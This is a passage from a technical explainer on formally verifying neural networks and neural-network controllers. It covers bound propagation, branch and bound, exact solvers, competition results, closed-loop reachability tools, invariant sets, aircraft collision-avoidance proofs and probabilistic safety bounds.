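| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |

A verifier can split either the input box or the neurons. Splitting inputs works well when the network has few of them. Li and colleagues' tool, α,β-CROWN, can split the widest side of the box, but it usually does better by splitting the side with the largest |aᵢ| × width, where aᵢ is that input's coefficient in the linear bound. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of the smaller boxes at once. But for an image with 3,072 pixel values, halving one value's range barely changes the bounds.

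Splitting a neuron creates two cases, active and inactive, and its ReLU is exactly linear in each. But the boundary between the cases usually cuts the input box along a slanted plane, or along a bent surface if the neuron lies deep in the network, so the inputs in each case don't form a box. Akinwande and colleagues point out that plain bound propagation can't account for such a constraint, so a split may not tighten the bound at all.

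β-CROWN handles this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to build constraints into an optimization. In the last example, suppose the first neuron is active, so x ≥ 0, and the other neuron's slope is currently 1. The upper line is then x − 2(x − ½) = 1 − x. Its maximum over the original box is 2, at x = −1, which this case excludes. β-CROWN adds a term βx with β ≥ 0. Since x is never negative in this case, the sum is still a valid upper bound. With β = 1 the sum is 1 everywhere, which is the true maximum of 1 − x for x ≥ 0. The algorithm tunes the multipliers and the slopes together, and a slope of ½ would lower the bound to 0.5.

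In a typical run, α,β-CROWN first searches for a violation using *projected gradient descent*, which moves an input step by step towards failure while keeping it inside the allowed box. If this finds nothing, the tool runs a single pass of bound propagation, then uses branch and bound only if that pass is inconclusive. It returns "unknown" if time runs out.

Like random simulation, gradient descent can miss a violation. Gowal and colleagues tested a seemingly robust network on an image of an eight. Gradient descent, run for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, found no change within the permitted size that made the network mislabel the image. An exhaustive search found a change within the same limit that made the network label it a two.

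### Exact methods

Some verifiers encode the network exactly and leave the case analysis to a general-purpose solver. In *mixed-integer programming*, each unstable ReLU y = ReLU(x) gets a variable z that must be 0 or 1, with four linear constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z)

Setting z = 1 forces y = x, and setting z = 0 forces y = 0. If z can be anything between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the same triangle as before, so the linear methods are simplified versions of this encoding. The solver uses branch and bound on the z variables. Gowal and colleagues checked their trained networks with the commercial solver Gurobi, with a limit of 10 minutes per image. When neither this nor a simpler linear program settled an image, they counted the image as a failure.

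*Satisfiability solvers* search for an input that breaks the property, or prove that none exists. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs. It lets some ReLU equations fail temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only when repairs keep failing. Marabou is its successor. Zhang and colleagues note that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with 300 neurons. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, also records combinations of active and inactive neurons that prove impossible, and skips later cases that contain them.

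Tools can compute the exact output set using *star sets*. A star set is like a zonotope, except that its factors αᵢ can have any linear constraints. The tool can compute the effect of an affine layer on a star exactly. At an unstable ReLU, it splits the star in two, adding the constraint "input at least zero" to one part and setting that coordinate to zero in the other. In the absolute-value example, the two parts are the positive and negative values of x, and together they give [0, 1]. The exact version can also return every input that breaks the property, so a developer can see how large the faulty region is. But each unstable neuron can double the number of stars, so tools such as NNV first try a looser version that encloses the two parts in one star.

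With enough splits, branch and bound also settles nearly every question about a ReLU network, because the network is linear once each neuron is fixed as active or inactive. In practice, these methods differ in how many cases they have to examine before time runs out.

### What verifiers can handle

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, tests these tools on equal-cost hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of them (94%) by proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

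SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for violations and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as the winner, though it also ran without a graphics processor.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft turn advisories | 13,000 | 5 | Advisory obeys a given rule | 186 of 186 |
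| LSNC-ReLU, small drone controller | 275 | 6 | Stability condition over a region of states | 80 of 80 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Label stays the same | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Label stays the same | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Label stays the same | 160 of 200 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Label stays the same | 123 of 200 |

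Checking small networks has become much faster. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, and the original checks took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. In 2026, three tools settled each of the 186 questions within a 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Verifiers answered every question about the largest network, VGGNet16, with an average of 20 minutes allowed per question, but left 77 open about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The drone controller is tiny, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties. The size of the input region matters more. Some of the VGGNet16 questions let only a single pixel vary, which probably leaves most neurons stable. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, isolates the effect of unstable neurons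 by rewriting a network to have more of them while computing the same function, which makes the same property harder to prove.

The percentages for photographs cover harder cases than typical images, because the benchmark designers removed those that plain CROWN could already prove. For the transformers, they also removed cases where a strong search found a violation. One tool, ACT, declared all 200 transformer cases safe, but any mistake would have been hard to detect because the known violations had been removed.

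Tests on complete sets of images are more informative. The proposer of a benchmark on certified training ran α,β-CROWN on six networks, all trained to be easy to verify, using 10,000 test images for each. With 1,000 seconds per image, it left 5% of the 60,000 cases undecided. One of the networks labels 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, there is a proof that the label stays correct when every pixel shifts by up to 2/255. Another 6.6% remained undecided, compared with 14.3% for a wider version of the same network.

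The tools also gave some wrong answers and reported some violations that turned out to be invalid, sometimes because of rounding. The organizers penalized eight of the 13 tools at least once, including α,β-CROWN for a single answer.

Controllers are usually at the easy end of this range. The cruise control's network is small enough for a modern verifier to bound one of its commands tightly in seconds. But the network issues 50 commands before the horizon, and each one changes the inputs for the next.

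## Why do bounds grow when the network and its environment are joined?

A simple way to analyze the closed loop is to bound the network's commands, then the plant's next states, and repeat. The combined bound can grow without limit even when both calculations are exact and the true reachable set is shrinking.

A loop with one state variable is enough to show this:

x′ = x + u
u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

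For positive x only the first ReLU is active, and for negative x only the second. In both cases u = −0.5x, so the policy halves the state at every step. If the state starts in [−1, 1], the true reachable set after ten steps is about [−0.001, 0.001].

Interval propagation bounds each ReLU to [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which is the network's exact range. The plant then adds [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] to get [−1.5, 1.5]. Each further step multiplies the bound by 1.5, so it reaches 57.7 after ten steps and would reach about 638 million after 50, the number of commands in the cruise control benchmark.

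The value 1.5 comes from pairing x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the network outputs 0.5 only when x = −1. This is the *dependency problem* of interval arithmetic, which also loosened the bounds inside the network. When a variable appears in two places in a calculation, interval arithmetic lets it take a different value in each. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) observe in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* that this approach in effect treats the controller as an adversary. It uses only the policy's output range, [−0.5, 0.5], so it gives the same bound to the harmful policy u = +0.5x, which has the same range and can actually reach 1.5.

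Analyzing the network more precisely doesn't solve the problem. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) describes early tools that computed the exact output set of a ReLU network at every step. The number of pieces in these sets grew so quickly that the tools had to merge them into convex sets or boxes, which often made the bounds very loose.

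Splitting the starting interval tightens the bound slowly. Each piece still becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step, because the same mistake occurs inside it. Reducing the ten-step bound to 0.01 takes about 6,400 pieces, and each extra step needs roughly 1.5 times as many. Splitting again at every step takes much less computation. If the analyst cuts the current interval into ten pieces, moves each one forward and encloses the results in a new interval, the width falls to 0.6 times its previous value. Ten steps then give a bound of 0.006 after 100 interval calculations.

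### Keeping the command as a function of the state

Linear relaxation can avoid the problem without any splitting, because it bounds the command by a function of x instead of by two numbers. Let both ReLUs have a lower line of slope a, between 0 and 1. For an upper bound on x′, ReLU(x) has a negative weight and takes its lower line, ax. ReLU(−x) has a positive weight and takes its upper line, (1 − x)/2. This gives

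x′ ≤ x − 0.5ax + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.25 + (0.75 − 0.5a)x

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5a. The lower bound is symmetric, so the computed set has a half-width of 1 − 0.5a. With a = 0 the bound never shrinks, and with a = 1 it is exact.

The best relaxation of a network depends on the plant it controls, so tuning the slope on the network alone would pick the wrong value here. The same lines bound the size of the command by 0.5 + 0.5a, so a = 0 gives its exact range, while a = 1 gives [−1, 1], which is twice as wide. But the bound on the loop is exact at a = 1. If the plant instead subtracted the command, so that x′ = x − u, the bound on the loop would be 1.5 + 0.5a, which is exact at a = 0.

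Jafarpour and colleagues apply this idea to plants that move continuously. They bound how strongly the plant's motion responds to the state and to the command, then combine these bounds with the slopes that CROWN finds for the network. In the scalar loop with a = 1, x′ changes by 1 per unit of state and by 1 per unit of command, and the upper line for the command has slope −0.75. The combined slope is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the command cancels most of the state's own effect. A method that reduces the command to a range before adding it loses the command's slope, so it misses this cancellation.

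Continuous motion also helps because a state can leave a box only through one of its faces. The method therefore needs to examine only states already at a variable's upper limit to find how fast that limit must rise. It tracks an upper and a lower limit for each of the n state variables, and one simulated run of these 2n limits encloses every run of the original system.

### Families of closed-loop tools

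Tools for closed loops differ mainly in how much of the link between state and command they preserve.

CORA and POLAR each use a single kind of set representation for both the network and the plant, which in CORA is the polynomial zonotope. Kochdumper and colleagues replace each neuron's activation function with a quadratic and add an interval that covers the error. For a ReLU on [−1, 1], one such quadratic is (x + 1)²/4, which is never below the ReLU and exceeds it by at most 0.25. In the scalar loop, the squared terms from the two ReLUs cancel because both contain the same x. This leaves 0.5x with an error of at most 0.125 in either direction, so the half-width is 0.625. An ordinary zonotope has to approximate each ReLU with a straight line, which gives a half-width of 0.75.

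| Method | Half-width after one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 1.5 | 57.7 |
| Linear relaxation, a = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zonotope | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Polynomial zonotope with quadratics | 0.625 | 0.009 |
| Linear relaxation, a = 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| True reachable set | 0.5 | 0.001 |

POLAR uses Taylor models and approximates each neuron by a Bernstein polynomial built from the activation function's values at evenly spaced points. A related method in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) gives each generator of a zonotope a unique label. When the plant's state and the network's command contain generators with the same label, the computer can combine them, which allows them to cancel.

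A shared representation has its own drawbacks. Quadratic approximations add terms to a polynomial zonotope at every layer, so Kochdumper and colleagues advise repeatedly reducing the number of terms in deep networks, which adds error. A shared representation also prevents the use of the specialized methods that make network verifiers fast.

CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach analyze the network and the environment separately and combine the results. CROWN-Reach uses linear relaxation for the network and Taylor models for the environment, immrax uses CROWN and interval methods, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes and Taylor models. These tools can use a fast network verifier, but they must translate between two representations at every control step. If the translation passes on only a range, the bound grows as it did in the scalar loop. If it passes on a linear function of the state plus an error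 term, only the error term is treated as independent of the state.

OVERTVerify and OvertPoly instead write the network and plant as one mixed-integer program. They encode the network's ReLUs exactly, using 0-or-1 variables. They enclose each nonlinear term in the plant between surfaces made of flat pieces, and use more 0-or-1 variables to select the piece. In the scalar loop, the solver would maximize x + u under constraints that tie u to x, and it would find exactly 0.5. But the program grows with the horizon. The cruise control's 100 neurons, copied for 50 steps, could need 5,000 of the 0-or-1 variables. The exact encoding also requires activation functions made of straight pieces, which excludes sigmoids.

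*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) obtains exact sets in another way, by computing all pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to after t steps. For the scalar loop after one step, these are the points (x, x/2). The second entries form the forward reachable set, and the first entries of the pairs whose second entry lies in a target form the backward one. The method stores these sets as *hybrid zonotopes*, which extend zonotopes with linear constraints and factors that must equal −1 or 1, so one set can have several separate pieces. It assumes that the plant is itself a ReLU network. To save computation, a user can limit the number of two-valued factors. The method then ranks the unstable ReLUs by the area of their triangle relaxations and relaxes some of them to stay within the limit.

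DeepNNC does not look inside the loop at all. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, point out that tight but separate analyses of network and plant give loose sets after a few control steps. Their tool simulates the whole loop from selected starts and uses a *Lipschitz constant* l, a limit on how much the final state can change per unit of change in the starting state. If starts p and q lead to r and s, no start between them can lead to a value below

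(r + s)/2 − l(q − p)/2

DeepNNC keeps dividing the interval with the lowest such bound until that bound is close to the lowest value seen in simulation. In the scalar loop, the true value of l for ten steps is 1/1,024, and with that value two simulations give the exact bound. But l is hard to obtain. Multiplying the separate limits for the plant and network gives 1.5 per step, or 57.7 over ten steps, so the first bound is no better than with intervals. If the tool estimated l too low, the bound could be wrong.

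### CLIPPER: one graph for the network and the plant

CLIPPER, which appeared in September 2026, brings the joint formulation to a fast network verifier. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues write the whole run as a *computation graph*, a diagram of elementary calculations in which each result feeds later ones. Every time step has its own copy of the network, nodes for the plant's nonlinear terms, and a linear layer that adds these to give the next state. The verifier can then carry linear bounds through the plant as it does through the layers of a network, and terms that depend on the same state can cancel.

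The plant's terms need linear bounds of their own. α,β-CROWN already has them for operations such as sines and products, and Li and colleagues show how to build closed loops from these. CLIPPER instead bounds a combined term, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, in one piece. It starts from an enclosure like OvertPoly's, with a grid of points that each have a lower and an upper value. Joining neighbouring values with flat pieces gives two surfaces with the function between them. CLIPPER then replaces each surface with a single plane. It can choose any slope a, because it then shifts the plane just far enough to clear every grid point:

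lower offset = smallest value of L(p) − a·p over the grid points p
upper offset = largest value of U(p) − a·p over the grid points p

Here L and U are the lower and upper values. As in α-CROWN, the bound is sound for any slope, so gradient steps can tune the slope.

For example, the function v² on [0, 2], with grid points at 0, 1 and 2, has valid upper values of 0, 1 and 4 and lower values 0.25 below each. With a slope of 2, the formulas give 2v − 1.25 ≤ v² ≤ 2v, a gap of 1.25. If CLIPPER splits the range at v = 1 and chooses new slopes, 1 on the left and 3 on the right, the gap falls to 0.25 on both sides.

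Treating a combined term as one piece is faster, but it gives looser bounds. On Unicycle, a simple car model with four state variables, Akinwande and colleagues compared their relaxation with two that break the term into elementary operations. After 15 steps without splitting, their relaxation took 12 seconds instead of 88, but its sets had about 3.3 times the volume. CLIPPER relies on splitting to recover the lost precision.

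CLIPPER applies branch and bound to the whole graph, much as α,β-CROWN does to a network. The result is sound because every run in a case belongs to at least one of the two halves it is split into.

CLIPPER can split a neuron into active and inactive cases, or split the range of a state variable at any time step. The second option includes ordinary input splitting, which cuts only the starting states. After such a cut, the two pieces can spread out and overlap long before the step where the bound is loose. A cut at a later step, such as step 15, separates the states at that step directly and tightens both the plant's enclosures and the network's input range there. CLIPPER compares possible splits by using gradients to compute how sensitive the final bound is to each node.

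On the benchmark controllers, CLIPPER never split a neuron. On Unicycle, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. Akinwande and colleagues attribute most of the looseness to the relaxed plant equations, so for controllers of this size, improving the network verifier alone would tighten the bounds little.

CLIPPER can run the graph in two ways. The first, *concrete* propagation, encloses the states in a box after every step and starts the next step from that box. It calls the branch-and-bound algorithm twice per variable, once for the lower limit and once for the upper. This keeps the link between state and command within each step, but the box discards the links between variables and between different times.

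*Symbolic* propagation carries linear bounds through several steps, back to the starting states and disturbances. In the rotating-square example of the wrapping effect, concrete propagation would enlarge the box at every step, while symbolic propagation would combine eight rotations into one map and return the original square. However, symbolic propagation takes more computation, because bounding each of 50 steps back to the start means passing through 1,275 copies of the loop instead of 50. CLIPPER therefore uses concrete propagation by default and symbolic propagation only at steps where the safety check fails.

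Symbolic propagation still needs boxes, because CLIPPER takes the ranges for its linear relaxations from an initial concrete pass. After a split at an intermediate step, CLIPPER restarts the concrete pass from each part, which gives each part narrower ranges for the rest of the horizon.

Akinwande and colleagues measured the value of intermediate splits with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component of a method. They ran CLIPPER on two systems until it had created 96 cases, once allowing splits at any time and once allowing splits of the starting states only.

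| System | Splits | Time | Volume of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 4 variables | Any time step | 108 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle, 4 variables | Starting states only | 86 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude Control, 6 variables | Any time step | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude Control, 6 variables | Starting states only | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |

On the two systems tested, intermediate splits made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller by volume than input splitting did. If the reduction is spread evenly over the variables, each interval is only about 8% narrower, and the runs took 25% and 15% longer. The experiment fixed the number of cases rather than the running time, so input splitting might close some of the gap if given equal time.

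CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, so it is still subject to wrapping when the set rotates. Akinwande and colleagues say this is probably why CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, did better on Unicycle and two robot navigation problems.

### FABRIC: meeting in the middle

An analysis can also shorten the forward calculation by working backward from the unsafe set or goal. FABRIC, an earlier method by Akinwande and colleagues, splits a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the starting states and B backward steps from the unsafe set or goal, then compares the two results at step F.

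To prove that the system avoids danger, FABRIC computes backward sets that over-approximate the states that may enter the unsafe set within B steps. The forward sets must not intersect the unsafe set up to step F, and the forward set at step F must not intersect any of the backward sets. To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC checks that the forward set at step F lies entirely inside an under-approximation of the states that must reach the goal. In the scalar loop, suppose the goal is to be in [−0.1, 0.1] after four steps. Every state in [−0.15, 0.15] reaches that goal in one step. The forward set after three steps is [−0.125, 0.125], which lies inside that interval, so the loop is proved to reach the goal.

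FABRIC computes a backward over-approximation, a box containing every state from which the system could reach the target in one step, by solving mixed-integer programs for the lowest and highest value of each variable. At first, the relaxations in these programs have to cover the system's whole operating domain, which makes them loose. FABRIC therefore uses the resulting box as the new domain, builds tighter relaxations over it and solves the programs again. It stops when the box barely shrinks, or after ten rounds. On an attitude control problem with six variables, this refinement reduced the box's volume by a factor of about 200.

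To compute an under-approximation, FABRIC generates a candidate box and uses forward analysis to check that every state in it reaches the target. One way to find candidates is to sample points from the backward over-approximation, keep those that reach the target, and fit a large box among them. Unreliable sampling doesn't affect soundness, because FABRIC accepts a box only if the forward check succeeds.

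Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone on three systems, each with three sizes of controller. The times for the largest controllers were:

| System | Steps forward + backward | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, a cart with a rotating actuator | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
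| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

FABRIC was more than seven times as fast as forward analysis for either property on this Unicycle problem. But one forward run can check both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate backward calculation for each. If a developer needs both proofs, it is fairer to add FABRIC's two times together, which makes it 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast on Unicycle across the three controller sizes. On attitude control, FABRIC saved time only for the avoidance property, and proving both properties took about twice as long as forward analysis. On TORA, which forward analysis handles in a few seconds, the backward calculations made the two proofs take about eight times as long.

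## Can a bound hold for unlimited time?

Set propagation proves a bound only up to the horizon, so the cruise control proof covers the first 5 seconds of braking and nothing later. Extending the horizon does not solve the problem, because a finite number of steps cannot cover unlimited time.

An *invariant set* does solve it. This is a set S of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside:

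f(x, π(x), w) ∈ S, for every x in S and every w in W

This condition concerns a single step. But if it holds, a state in S stays in S at the next step, and by the same argument at every step after that. If S contains all the allowed starting states and no unsafe ones, the policy is safe for as long as the model stays accurate.

Not every developer needs a bound that holds for unlimited time. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that some failures appear early or not at all, and that a model with drifting parameters may be invalid over long periods anyway. A landing takes only minutes, but two aircraft can fly side by side for hours, and nobody knows in advance how long a motorway trip will last.

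The hard part is finding S. Analysts either assemble it from small pieces of the state space or describe it with a formula.

### Dividing the states into cells

The loop that halves its state, x′ = x + u with u = −0.5x, is again enough to show the idea. It obviously never leaves [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic on the whole interval cannot confirm this, because it gives [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and grows from there. Now cut [−1, 1] into four cells and bound each one separately:

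| Cell | Range of u | Bound on the next state | Possible next cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = [−1, −0.5] | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 0] | A, B |
| B = [−0.5, 0] | [0, 0.25] | [−0.5, 0.25] | B, C |
| C = [0, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0] | [−0.25, 0.5] | B, C |
| D = [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, −0.25] | [0, 0.75] | C, D |

All four bounds lie inside [−1, 1], so the loop never leaves that interval, however long it runs.

The last column defines a graph, with an arrow from each cell to the cells the state might enter next. Such a graph is called a *finite abstraction* because it replaces infinitely many states with a few cells. It keeps an arrow wherever the calculation cannot exclude a transition. (A boundary point such as 0 belongs to two cells, and an arrow to either is enough.) To check safety, a computer follows the arrows from the starting cells and marks every cell it reaches. This search must end because there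 are finitely many cells, but it covers runs of any length. It can also find smaller invariant sets. For example, the arrows from B and C lead only to B and C, so a state in [−0.5, 0.5] stays there.

A safety result for the graph carries over to the real system under three conditions:

- Every allowed starting state lies in a starting cell.
- If the real system can move from x to x′, and x lies in cell c, then an arrow leads from c to a cell that contains x′.
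- Every cell that contains an unsafe state counts as unsafe.

The link between states and cells is then a *simulation relation*. By induction, every real run matches some path through the graph step for step, so if no path leads to an unsafe cell, no run reaches an unsafe state. The argument doesn't require states to be positions or speeds, so it also applies to software agents.

The converse fails because the graph can contain paths that no real run follows. The arrow from D to itself is an example. The real loop maps [0.5, 1] to [0.25, 0.5], which lies in C. The larger bound comes from the dependency problem again, which here pairs x = 1 with u = −0.25. The arrow gives the graph a path that stays in D forever, which blocks any proof that the state moves towards zero.

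*Refinement* removes these spurious paths. When the search finds a path that violates the requirement, the tool checks whether any real run follows it. If none does, the tool splits a cell on the path and recomputes the arrows. When D is split at 0.75, states in [0.5, 0.75] move to [0.125, 0.5], which is inside C, and states in [0.75, 1] move to [0.25, 0.625], which is covered by C and the lower half of D. Neither half has an arrow to itself. After the mirror-image split of A, the graph proves that every run enters [−0.5, 0.5] within two steps and then stays there.

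In this example, refining the grid can never prove that the state converges to zero. With cells of any width w, the bound for [w, 2w] is [0, 1.5w], so this cell keeps its spurious arrow. A finer grid proves only that the state gets within 2w of zero.

The main drawback is the number of cells. If each state variable is divided into ten intervals, a system with four variables has 10,000 cells and one with twelve has a trillion. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that this often limits how many variables such methods can handle.

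### Collision avoidance between aircraft

The verification competition's questions about the ACAS Xu networks concern a single piece of advice to a pilot. Julian and Kochenderfer asked whether a pilot who keeps following such advice stays safe for unlimited time in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Because parts of the real system were not public, they built two open-source imitations. One, called VerticalCAS, issues one of nine advisories every second, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

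The original design is a table of scores for 36.4 million situations. Nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, compress it from 1.22 GB to 103 KB. Their advisories match the table's 94.9% of the time. The other 5% or so could include dangerous mistakes. The unsafe set consists of near midair collisions, where the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

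The analysis had four steps:

1. Divide the possible combinations of relative altitude, climb rate and time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation into 653,600 cells, with thinner cells where the altitudes are close.
2. Use the network verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that each network could give anywhere in each cell. This took 52.5 million queries and 5.5 hours of processor time.
3. For each of those advisories, bound the states one second later over all permitted pilot accelerations, and draw arrows to every cell that the bound touches.
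4. Start from all the cells 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation and follow the arrows until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

At each step they also added the cells at the highest and lowest altitudes, since another aircraft can arrive from above or below at any time. The set stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation, and no cell in it was unsafe. Every later step reproduces the same cells, so the aircraft remain separated even if they fly alongside each other indefinitely.

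The proof depends on how pilots respond. In the base case, a pilot told to climb or descend accelerates at exactly 12.2 ft/s², or 13.4 for the stronger advisories, and a pilot with no advisory accelerates by at most 3 ft/s² in either direction. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened each range by a margin on both sides:

| Margin (ft/s²) | Smallest possible vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Proved safe |
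|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | No |

A margin of 5 ft/s² covers more than the range the table's designers assumed for pilots who follow an advisory, but less than the range they assumed for pilots without one (8 ft/s² compared with 10.7 ft/s²). The other aircraft always flies level in this analysis.

The analysis also exposed a design flaw. If pilots may respond up to three seconds late, near collisions become reachable because the networks can keep reversing their advice. Suppose the other aircraft is slightly above and the network advises a descent. A pilot still following an earlier instruction to climb may pass above the other aircraft. The network then advises a climb, and the cycle can start again. The proof succeeded with an added rule that blocks a second reversal.

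The second system, HorizontalCAS, advises turns instead. It needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, and its proof covers much less. The base case assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and that pilots turn at exactly the advised rate. The proof failed when the turn rates were given even a slight margin. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to issue warnings more readily, which allowed a margin of 0.2 degrees per second, but the designers of the table had assumed that the other aircraft could turn at up to 1 degree per second. The method also failed when both aircraft had the same speed, because the cells were imprecise and the analysis therefore included approaches closer than were really possible. Allowing position errors of up to 5% of the distance took about 100 times as much computation and produced no proof.

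### Invariant sets without a grid

A grid can only divide a bounded region, but a car's position on the road can increase forever. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) therefore combines set propagation with a search for an invariant set. The method computes the over-approximations O₀, O₁, O₂ and so on, and after each step checks whether the newest one lies inside the union of the earlier ones. If it does, the union is invariant, and the only remaining check is that it contains no unsafe state.

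Whether this happens depends on the choice of shape. The method uses *template polyhedra*, shapes with flat faces whose directions the user fixes in advance. A box limits each variable separately, while an octagon also limits the sums and differences of pairs of variables.

Boxes failed on a version of the cruise control in which the lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s. They lost the link between the two cars' positions, so the computed sets soon included a crash. Octagons preserved the gap between the cars, but they also bounded each car's position, which grew at every step, so no new set fitted inside the old ones. Bacci and colleagues designed a template that bounds the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the follower's acceleration, but not the cars' positions. With this template, the sets eventually repeated.

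They tested policies from reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error on rewards, with a limit of 300 seconds per proof:

| Task | Policies proved safe | Average time for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor errors up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Balance a pole on a cart, 0.001 s time step | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
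| Balance a pole on a cart, 0.02 s time step | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

Training episodes for the cruise control lasted at most 1,000 steps, so the 20 proofs show that those policies stay safe for far longer than any episode they were trained on. Bacci and colleagues interpret the drop from 20 to 5 as a loss of safety under sensor errors, but their method returns only "safe" or an inconclusive answer, so some of the other 17 policies may be safe too. The proofs for the pole allow the cart to roll any distance, whereas the standard version of the task also requires it to stay on a short track.

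### When chance is part of the model

Worst-case analysis ignores likelihood. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that one very unlikely pattern of accelerations is therefore enough to make a collision avoidance system count as unsafe. If the probabilities are known, an analyst can assign them to the arrows of the graph and bound the probability of failure instead.

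The resulting model is a *Markov decision process*. Each cell has one or more choices, and each choice leads to other cells with given probabilities. States in the same cell may behave differently, and the abstraction loses those differences. To account for them, the analyst divides the cell into parts, makes each part a choice, and assumes the worst one.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this model for policies whose commands sometimes misfire. In their tests, each command had a 20% chance of executing twice. For a pendulum, bounding the probability of failure over just seven steps took about 160,000 cells, which grew to about 225,000 after refinement. The whole computation took around 50 minutes.

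Fixed probabilities are not always enough. If a policy chooses its actions at random, or if gusts of wind push the state around, the probability of entering a given cell usually varies with the exact state. An *interval Markov decision process* therefore gives each arrow a lower and an upper probability. Let p(c, k) be the bound on the probability of failure within k steps from cell c. It is 1 if c contains an unsafe state. Otherwise it is 0 for k = 0, and for larger k

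p(c, k) = max Σ q(c′) p(c′, k − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next cells c′. The maximum is over all the choices in c and over all probabilities q that lie within the intervals and add up to 1.

Suppose that, within some cell, a policy brakes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 and accelerates otherwise. Braking leads to a cell with a failure bound of 0.01, and accelerating leads to one with a bound of 0.2. The worst case is the lowest probability of braking, which gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.067.

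In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) applied this to networks that choose randomly among two or three actions. They bound each action's probability with mixed-integer programming and split a cell until no action's probability varies by more than a set amount within it. To decide where to split, they sample the policy at 1,000 points and find the boundary that best separates high probabilities from low ones. They proved that the true probability of failure is never above the computed one.

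The bounds varied greatly with the settings. For a cruise control policy over seven steps, the bound on the probability of a crash ranged from 0.62, using boxes and half an hour of computation, to 0.031, using octagons and two and a half hours. A developer who saw only the first number would reject the policy. Within three hours, the analysis could typically handle at most 20 steps for a bouncing ball, seven for the cruise control and six for a pendulum.

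Unlimited time is also a problem in principle for probabilistic bounds. If a system takes ten steps a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, it is more likely than not to fail within about 19 hours, and its probability of failure approaches 1 as it keeps running. The probability stays below 1 only if the risk per step falls towards zero quickly enough, for example because the system settles into an invariant set that contains no unsafe states.

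### Barrier functions

Instead of listing the cells of an invariant set, an analyst can describe the set with a formula. A *barrier function* B assigns a number to each state, zero or higher inside the set and negative outside. It proves safety if

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every allowed starting state,
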